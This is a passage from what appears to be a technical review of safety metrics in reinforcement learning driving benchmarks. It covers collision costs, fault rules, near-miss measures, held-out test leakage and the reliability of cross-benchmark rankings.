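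Counting a collision only in the step when contact begins would remove the problem. The simulator could record the impact speed and the type of object in the same step. MetaDrive's documentation already suggests logging what the car hit, and users can log the impact speed the same way.

### Whose fault a collision was

NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built on recorded traffic, counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. The agent sees a recorded scene and plans a path, and a simulated car follows that path for four seconds. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements (log replay), so if the agent brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may hit it through no fault of the agent's.

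Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define three kinds of at-fault collision:

- The ego vehicle hits something stationary.
- The front of the ego vehicle hits anything.
- The side of the ego vehicle hits something while it is in an intersection or straddling lanes.

NAVSIM's collision score is 1 if there is no at-fault collision, 0.5 if there is one with a static object such as a cone, and 0 if there is one with a person or a vehicle. It multiplies the rest of the score, so an at-fault collision with a cone halves the total and one with a person or a vehicle reduces it to zero. MetaDrive's default costs are the same for hitting a cone as for hitting a car. NAVSIM still gives the same score for hitting a person as for hitting a vehicle, and for a touch at walking pace as for a fatal impact.

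The rule assigns fault by the position of the impact and takes little account of what led to it. A car that brakes hard for no reason and is struck from behind has caused the crash by any ordinary standard, but NAVSIM does not count it as at fault. The rule also depends on accurate data. On the unfiltered recordings, the human drivers' paths averaged 99.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Each counted collision loses 50 or 100 points, so at least 0.6% of the scenes contained one. At 36 km/h, that would be a collision about every 7 km, far more often than people crash. Dauner and colleagues explain that human failures in their test often come from wrongly drawn outlines of other objects or from an overestimate of the ego vehicle's size. They removed the scenes in which the human driver scored below 80.

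Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, assigns fault by what each driver did before the impact. Its central rule is a minimum distance between a car and the one ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes the worst case: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a throughout the response time and then brakes at only b_min. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

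Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A rear driver who follows more closely and hits the car ahead is to blame. If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, that driver has created the danger, and the rear driver is not to blame as long as they brake at b_min or harder in response.

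A simulator that records positions and speeds could turn this rule into a cost of 1 for each step in which the ego vehicle is too close and fails to respond properly. The safe distance would depend on the constants chosen. In the example, raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² reduces it from 40 metres to 22. The same following distance could therefore count as safe in one benchmark that uses RSS and unsafe in another.

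Fault is also a poor substitute for harm. A child who runs into the road may be entirely to blame and still die. If a cost left out all collisions that other people caused, the agent would have no reason to slow down beside a crowded pavement. RSS partly avoids this by requiring a driver to prevent a crash whenever they can do so without causing another. NAVSIM's three criteria don't include this duty. A benchmark could report all collisions and the share that were the ego vehicle's fault.

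### Measuring danger before contact

Time to collision, which Pu and colleagues used for pedestrians, is the usual measure of a near miss. For one car following another, it is

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. NAVSIM calculates it by projecting the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading. A plan passes if its time to collision always stays above 0.9 seconds. A plan that fails loses 5 of the 12 points that NAVSIM divides among time to collision, progress and comfort.

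A fixed threshold of 0.9 seconds gives very different margins at different speeds. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 4.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h and has 7.5 metres available, so it can avoid a stationary obstacle. At 80 km/h, it needs 31 metres but has only 20, so it hits the obstacle at 47 km/h even if it brakes at once.

Time to collision also misses danger when two road users are close but not on course to collide. A car that follows another at 100 km/h with a one-metre gap has an infinite time to collision as long as their speeds match, although it would violate RSS. A car that passes a cyclist too closely also has an infinite time to collision, because the two are moving in parallel.

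Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, propose a cost that depends on whether the car can still escape. They calculate it in three stages:

1. A function h measures how close the car is to trouble at this moment. It combines the overlap between the car's outline and the obstacle's with the car's tendency to skid. It is negative when the car is safe and positive when it has hit something or lost stability.
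2. A second function, V, estimates the highest value that h will reach over the next few seconds if the car steers and brakes as well as possible while disturbances such as an uneven surface work against it. If V is zero or less, a safe way out exists.
3. The cost is V/ε, where ε is a positive constant, with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1.

With ε = 0.5, for example, a car with V = −0.1 has a cost of 0, one with V = 0.2 has a cost of 0.4, and one with V = 0.5 or more has a cost of 1. A car speeding towards a wall on ice therefore starts to incur cost once it is no longer certain to avoid the wall, even if the wall is many metres away, and a faster car starts to incur it earlier.

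Calculating V exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so Jiang, Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. The data came from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional test drivers. The researchers then used SAC with a Lagrange multiplier to train agents in simulation to steer around one stationary obstacle on a slippery road. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

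| Cost | Multiplier update | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, looking ahead | With a controller | 100% | 100% |
| h, present moment only | With a controller | 100% | 70% |
| V, looking ahead | Standard | 100% | 90% |

All three versions would have ranked equally on collisions alone. They differed only after the car had passed the obstacle, when some left the road or turned too far. Ten runs are too few to confirm that looking ahead helped. If the costs worked equally well, a gap of three or more failures would still arise by chance about 21% of the time.

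Jiang, Zhao and colleagues also drove a real car with the trained policy, at about 54 km/h on a slippery test track. It avoided the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. They also report a lower peak value of V, but this is weak evidence because the agent was trained to keep V low. The sideways speed is an independent measure, although they describe only one comparison.

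They argue that a graded cost preserves information about severity that a cost of 0 or 1 would discard. Severity here means how far the car goes beyond the safe boundary, not how badly it would hurt someone, so a skid on an empty road can have the same cost as an unavoidable collision. The obstacle in their tests was a stationary box, and they leave moving obstacles to future work. Estimating V near a pedestrian would require assumptions about how suddenly the person might step out, and those assumptions would determine how early the cost began.

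Some designers deliberately leave out near misses. The highway-env documentation favors a simple reward for speed and avoiding collisions, from which safe following distances should emerge by themselves. Keeping a safe distance benefits the agent because the car ahead might brake at any time, but this works only if simulated drivers sometimes brake unexpectedly during training and the collision penalty is large enough to influence the agent's behavior.

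### From cost per episode to crashes per mile

Road safety researchers usually divide crashes by distance driven. Li and colleagues' SAC-Lag agent averaged a cost of 1.90 and a reward of 324 per episode in MetaDrive. That reward corresponds to roughly 324 metres of driving, so the agent incurred 9.4 cost steps per mile.

For human drivers, Tefft cites American government figures for 2009, when crashes killed 4,092 pedestrians and injured an estimated 59,000. Americans drove about three trillion miles that year, or about 50 million miles per pedestrian injury and 700 million per pedestrian death. The CARLA rates in the table come from Koran and colleagues' measurements of TransFuser++.

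| Driver | Event | Rate per million miles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag in MetaDrive | Step with a cost | 9,400,000 |
| TransFuser++ in CARLA | Collision with a vehicle | 2,600,000 |
| TransFuser++ in CARLA | Collision with a pedestrian | 320,000 |
| American drivers, 2009 | Pedestrian injured | 0.02 |
| American drivers, 2009 | Pedestrian killed | 0.0014 |

These rates do not show that the simulated drivers are millions of times more dangerous than people. The MetaDrive figure counts steps rather than crashes, and it includes cones and road edges but no pedestrians. The CARLA figures count collisions, including some that would hurt nobody, while the American figures count only people who were hurt.

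Designers also make the simulated roads dangerous so that almost every stretch tests the driver. The rate per mile therefore depends mostly on how many hazards they added.

To estimate a real crash rate from such a test, researchers need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads:

expected deaths per mile = sum over situations of f × q × p(v),

where f is how often the situation arises per mile, q is the probability that the agent hits someone in it, and p(v) is the risk of death at the impact speed. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out late once in 100,000 miles and the agent hits one in ten of them at 32 km/h. It then hits one person per million miles and kills 0.01, about seven times the American rate for 2009. The frequency is invented, but the example shows why a 90% success rate in emergencies is not reassuring. Benchmarks usually measure only q.

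Models already exist for some of these missing factors. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues used reconstructed German crashes to build pedestrian injury risk models, intended for evaluating automated vehicles in dense American cities. The driverless taxi company Waymo lists this work on its website. German crashes may understate the risk in American cities, since Monfort and Mueller found that American pedestrians suffer serious injuries at lower speeds, probably because the vehicles are taller.

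Simulating enough ordinary driving to compare injury rates is not a practical alternative. To show with 95% confidence that an agent injures fewer pedestrians per mile than American drivers did in 2009, it would have to drive about 150 million miles without injuring one. At MetaDrive's speed of about 300 steps per second and one metre per step, that would take a single copy of the simulator 25 years. The result would also be valid only if the simulated pedestrians behaved like real ones.

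### The case for a cost of 0 or 1

A simple cost lets two laboratories that run the same simulator with the same settings agree on whether the car touched something, and readers can interpret the result without accepting a model of injury. A cost based on an injury risk curve would change whenever a newer study replaced that curve. Replacing Tefft's curve with Monfort and Mueller's would reduce the cost of hitting a pedestrian at 37 km/h by about four-fifths, and results published before and after the change would no longer be comparable.

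A cost equal to the risk of death could also teach an agent to push through crowds at low speed. At 10 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a risk of about 0.07%, so hitting about 1,400 people would add up to the same cost as one certain death. A cost of 1 for any contact with a person avoids this, and it reflects the reasonable view that a car should not hit people at any speed.

Simple costs avoid only some value judgements. Giving a cone, a car and a person the same cost of 1 is itself a judgement, and few people would defend it. Weighting each event by injury would replace it with a more explicit judgement that people could still dispute.

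Researchers can train with a simple cost and still report harm in more detail. They would need to publish what the car hit in each collision, the impact speed and which side of the car made contact, along with the distance driven in the test. Readers could then apply their preferred injury curve or fault rule, and recalculate old results when better curves appeared. Simulators already track most of these quantities, so researchers would mainly need to record them.

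The table applies the five questions to Safety Gym's hazards and to the three driving simulators. The driving simulators improve most on the first question and hardly at all on the second and third.

| Question | Safety Gym | MetaDrive's safe task | CARLA Leaderboard | highway-env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be hurt? | Nobody | People in other cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles | People in other cars |
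| How badly? | 0 or 1 per step | 1 per step at any speed | Fixed coefficient for each type of collision, at any speed | Fixed penalty or cost at any speed |
| Whose fault was it? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not considered in collisions | Not considered in collisions |
| How often per distance driven? | Cost per 1,000 steps | Cost per episode | Score per route, with infractions per kilometre listed separately | Cost per trip or share of steps |
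| Do near misses count? | Only through an optional setting for moving blocks | No | No, though running a red light counts without contact | In two of the three constrained studies |

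## Whether results carry over to new roads, real traffic and other benchmarks

An agent with a low cost may have learned to drive safely in general, or only on the roads where it trained. Researchers check this with held-out scenarios, which use maps and traffic the agent did not meet in training. Recorded traffic and real cars are harder tests because the roads and the other drivers differ from those in training.

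### New generated roads

Li and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting in MetaDrive's safe driving task. They trained two versions of PPO, one with reward shaping and one with a Lagrange multiplier, on different numbers of generated maps and compared the cost per episode on the training maps with the cost on new ones. With few training maps, both versions had high costs on new roads even when their training costs were low. Training on more maps lowered the cost on new roads.

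A cost limit does not prevent this problem, because during training it applies to the average cost over episodes that all take place on the training maps. Once the agent's average cost on those maps falls below the limit, the multiplier falls too, even if the agent would handle an unfamiliar junction badly.

The ordinary driving task, which has no scattered obstacles, showed the same pattern. Agents trained on a single map did much worse on new maps. With more training maps, success on new maps rose, crashes and road departures fell, and the gap between new and familiar roads closed. This is encouraging for generated roads, but it also means that a cost from a single road, such as SafeDreamer's 2.2, is weak evidence about any other road.

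### An error that put training roads in the test

A mistake in the settings can defeat a held-out test without any warning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, report that MetaDrive picks each road with the formula

scenario number = seed mod number of scenarios,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The default number of scenarios is 100. Tetteh and Fleming had reserved seeds 10000 to 10019 for testing. Dividing 10000 by 100 leaves a remainder of 0, and dividing 10019 by 100 leaves 19, so the 20 "new" roads were scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set.

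The researchers report catastrophes rather than collisions. A catastrophe is an episode whose total cost exceeds 100, four times the limit of 25, so a single brief impact would not count. In the faulty test, the catastrophe rate was about 40% for both PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lag) and their own method, which adds the image-and-text network CLIP. They write that this result would have suggested that such networks add nothing in traffic.

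They then raised the number of scenarios to 10,000. The table shows the corrected results at three levels of difficulty, with 20 test trips for each trained agent.

| Level | Agents per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lag | Catastrophes, with CLIP | Over the limit, PPO-Lag | Over the limit, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 30% | 35% | 43% | 38% |
| Medium | 5 | 41% | 26% | 51% | 35% |
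| Hard | 5 | 33% | 31% | 36% | 39% |

The correction may be incomplete. By the same formula, dividing 10000 by 10,000 leaves 0 and dividing 10019 leaves 19, so the test roads are still scenarios 0 to 19, but in a larger pool. Suppose an agent drives 2,000 training episodes, each on a random road. With 100 scenarios, it drives each test road about 20 times. With 10,000, it has an 18% chance of driving any particular test road at least once. The new setting therefore probably removed most of the overlap, but not all of it. Separate ranges of scenarios for training and testing, as in the example in MetaDrive's documentation, would remove it completely.

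Testing on familiar roads should make agents look better than they are, yet PPO-Lag's catastrophe rate was about 40% before the correction and 41% at the medium level after it. Only the CLIP agents' rate changed much. Tetteh and Fleming used the new setting for all their MetaDrive runs, so the agents probably also trained on more varied roads, and the CLIP agents may have gained more from that variety. The comparison does not separate the effect of better training from the effect of a fairer test.

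### What the vision-language method achieved

CLIP compares each camera image with four written descriptions of good driving and four of danger, such as a car about to crash. The scores for good driving add to the reward. When CLIP cannot clearly tell safe from dangerous, a gate reduces its influence. The average danger score D, between 0 and 1, also enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier:

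λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035 × (J_C − 25) + 0.01 × (D − 0.5)).

Tetteh and Fleming intend the last term to raise λ before collisions accumulate, but the term is very small. At the hard level, D averaged about 0.60, which adds 0.001 to λ at each update, while an average cost one unit above the limit adds 0.035. In a racing task from Safety-Gymnasium, removing the term from a version without the gate raised the cost only from 40.2 to 40.7, and Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that this difference is not significant. CLIP's effect on the reward more likely explains the improvement in MetaDrive.

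The only clear improvement was at the medium level, where catastrophes fell by 15 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 26). The interval is based on 100 trips per method, but only five agents made those trips, and trips by the same agent tend to have similar outcomes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the same team's other 2026 study, reports a difference of 11.5 points between two groups of agents with identical settings.

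Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the method needs danger to be visible for several frames before contact. Merging cars at the medium level provide this, while in sparse traffic the camera rarely shows a collision coming. They blame the hard-level results on the multiplier λ, which ended anywhere between 0.10 and 0.93, depending partly on whether the first batch of training happened to have a low cost. The agent that ended at 0.10 had catastrophes on 55% of its trips. Starting λ at 0.5 instead of 0.001 lowered the overall catastrophe rate at this level from 31% to 25%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both explanations are plausible, but the one about visibility in particular needs a test that varies how long the danger is in view. Even at the medium level, the better method had a catastrophe on one trip in four.

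### Recorded traffic

MetaDrive can also rebuild scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Li and colleagues used 1,000 of these for training and another 100, carefully hand-picked, for testing. They ran three experiments.

In the first, they trained SAC agents on recorded scenes, using training sets of nine different sizes. Agents trained on larger sets drove better in the recorded test scenes. With more than 100 training scenes, the agents did slightly better in the test than in training, perhaps because the raw training scenes included noisy and invalid cases.

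In the second experiment, the PPO agents trained on generated roads were tested in recorded scenes. Training on more generated maps did not improve their driving there, although it had improved their driving on new generated roads.

Li and colleagues trained SAC agents on 100 scenes each, varying the share of recorded scenes from none to all and using generated scenes for the rest. A larger share of recorded scenes raised the success rate in the recorded test but lowered it in training, which suggests that recorded scenes are harder. Because each recorded scene replaced a generated one, the experiment shows that recorded scenes are more useful than generated ones for improving results on the recorded test. It does not test whether adding generated scenes to a recorded set would help.

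Li and colleagues conclude that training scenes need to resemble real ones, and their results support this, but the roads may not be the main difference between the two. On generated roads, an agent can learn to rely on other cars to brake for it. The recorded scenes used log replay, so the cars there did not react to the agent, and training on more generated maps would not teach it to cope with that. In another MetaDrive mode, cars start from their recorded positions and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Testing the same agents in both modes would show how much of the gap comes from the roads and how much from the unresponsive traffic.

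None of these agents had a cost limit, so the experiments do not show whether an agent that stays within its limit on generated roads would also do so in recorded traffic.

### Real vehicles

There is much less evidence from real vehicles. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues' test-track drive shows that one emergency manoeuvre can carry over from simulation. It does not show that policies with a low cost in a traffic benchmark crash less on the road. Testing that would require driving several policies in both settings and checking whether the ones that were safer in simulation were also safer on the road.

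Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained in MetaDrive could cause accidents in a real vehicle. Tetteh and Fleming are more optimistic and call their method well suited to moving from simulation to reality. They note that CLIP needs only about 7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, while a car that acts 25 times a second has 40 milliseconds between actions. They also cite their results in several simulators, but they trained new agents in each one. The results therefore show that the training method works in more than one simulator, but not whether a trained agent can move between them.

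If training in simulation does not carry over, an agent may have to keep learning on real roads, where every cost it incurs is a real event. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) starts from this problem. Its algorithm, COX-Q, learns from stored experience and limits how much the agent explores while gathering more. Suppose the cost limit is 10, the expected cost is 8, and a full exploratory change in the agent's action would add 4. COX-Q then makes half the change, which brings the expected cost to the limit.

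Li, Kooij and Spaan tested COX-Q only in simulation. The method works only if the agent's cost estimates are accurate, and they acknowledge that it does not control the cost effectively early in training, when the agent has little data. On a real road, the agent would also drive worst at that stage.

### Whether driving tasks rank methods differently

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends MetaDrive as a complement to robot suites because of its traffic. But researchers comparing algorithms could skip the slower driving tests if methods always ranked in the same order on driving and robot tasks.

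The best data on whether results carry over to other benchmarks come from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which tests six offline methods on 28 DSRL tasks. Nine tasks use MetaDrive, eleven use Safety-Gymnasium and eight use Bullet-Safety-Gym, where simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle without leaving a safe region. LSPC-S is the cautious first stage of the paper's own method, and LSPC-O also seeks reward. The table ranks the methods by average cost and average reward on each suite, where 1 is the lowest cost or the highest reward.

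| Method | Cost, MetaDrive | Cost, Safety-Gymnasium | Cost, Bullet | Reward, MetaDrive | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, safe trips only | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| FISOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| LSPC-S | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
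| LSPC-O | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For n methods, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks.

| Suites compared | Cost | Cost without Constraints Penalized Q-learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
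| MetaDrive and Safety-Gymnasium | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| MetaDrive and Bullet | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The two robot suites rank the methods very similarly, while MetaDrive seems to rank them differently. One method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning, causes almost all of the difference in the cost rankings. It hardly drives on MetaDrive but moves readily in the two tasks where a car-like robot presses buttons, and its costs there are 9.7 and 12.5 times the limit. Without it, the suites rank the other five methods by cost in nearly the same order.

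The reward rankings differ mainly because of the two LSPC versions, which place first and second on MetaDrive but second and fourth, or second and sixth, on the robot suites. Among the four older methods, the reward ranking on MetaDrive has a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking on each robot suite. The driving tasks therefore add some information, mostly about which methods freeze and how well one new method performs.

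Methods do not necessarily rank the same on MetaDrive as on other tasks that resemble driving. Six of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a car-like robot moves around hazards, look more like driving than the other five, in which robots run under a speed limit. Yet the reward correlation with MetaDrive is −0.71 for the six car tasks and 0.60 for the five running tasks. The negative figure is sensitive to small differences, because two methods are almost tied on the car tasks and swapping them would change it to −0.49. LSPC-O, the best method on MetaDrive, stayed within the safety limit on the two button tasks by achieving almost nothing, with normalised rewards of −0.01 and −0.12.

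Part of the difference may come from the recorded data rather than the tasks. Liu and colleagues' data has about 1,800 trips per task for Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1,000 for MetaDrive, and the extra trips could help some methods more than others.

Fewer comparisons are available for agents that learn by driving. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a penalty that becomes a small bonus when the cost is below the limit. If x is the amount over the limit, the penalty is x when x is positive and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative, so the bonus cannot exceed α. They compare the method with PPO and eight constrained algorithms on three groups of robot tasks. On MetaDrive, they compare it only with two multi-agent versions of PPO. They measure the total reward of a group of cooperating cars and find similar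 performance. Because they treat reward as the main objective in the MetaDrive test, the test does not show whether the method's safety results carry over to driving.

Methods' settings also complicate comparisons between suites. Hazra and colleagues set their method's α parameter to 0.5 for the running robots, 0.1 for Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks and 1.0 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. With α at 0.1, the method often exceeded the cost limit but earned much more reward. A method may keep its rank across suites only because its designers retuned it for each one.

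COX-Q's driving tests use SMARTS, a simulator designed for interactions between many vehicles, so they provide no evidence of how methods would rank in MetaDrive, CARLA or highway-env. Li, Kooij and Spaan also set different cost limits for their robot tasks, 5 for running and 10 for navigation, so raw costs are not comparable between those two types of task either.

Tetteh and Fleming compared the same two methods on three suites. In the racing task, PPO-Lag had catastrophes on 2% of test trips and the CLIP method on 8%, but the PPO-Lag agent barely moved. On a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, the rates were 7.5% for PPO-Lag and 5.0% for the CLIP method, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither result would have predicted the 15-point improvement at MetaDrive's medium level, or the lack of a clear improvement at the other two levels.

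### How many trained agents a comparison needs

All these rankings are based on few training runs. The LSPC results average three random seeds. With six methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Small differences in cost can also change the correlation. On MetaDrive, Constraints Penalized Q-learning has a normalised cost of 0.06 and FISOR has 0.08. Swapping their ranks would raise the cost correlation between MetaDrive and Safety-Gymnasium from 0.09 to 0.37.

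With three agents per method, a result is only borderline statistically significant even if every agent trained with one method beats every agent trained with the other. Six agents can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 20. Tetteh and Fleming trained two more agents with their main method for the racing task, which lowered this minimum probability to 1 in 56 for comparisons with three baseline agents.

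The original MetaDrive experiments used five agents per method, which was enough to establish only large differences. The success rates of Li and colleagues' SAC-Lag agents had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If both groups vary that much, two methods have to differ by about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The difference in cost between SAC-Lag and SAC with reward shaping is large enough to be convincing, but their success rates differed by only about nine points, so the constraint may not have reduced the number of completed trips at all.

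Detecting a five-point difference in success would take at least 32 agents per method. Tetteh and Fleming took 14 hours to train one agent at MetaDrive's medium level without CLIP and 16.5 hours with it. Training 32 of each would take 976 hours, or about 41 days on one machine. All the experiments in their paper together used about 660 hours of processor time.
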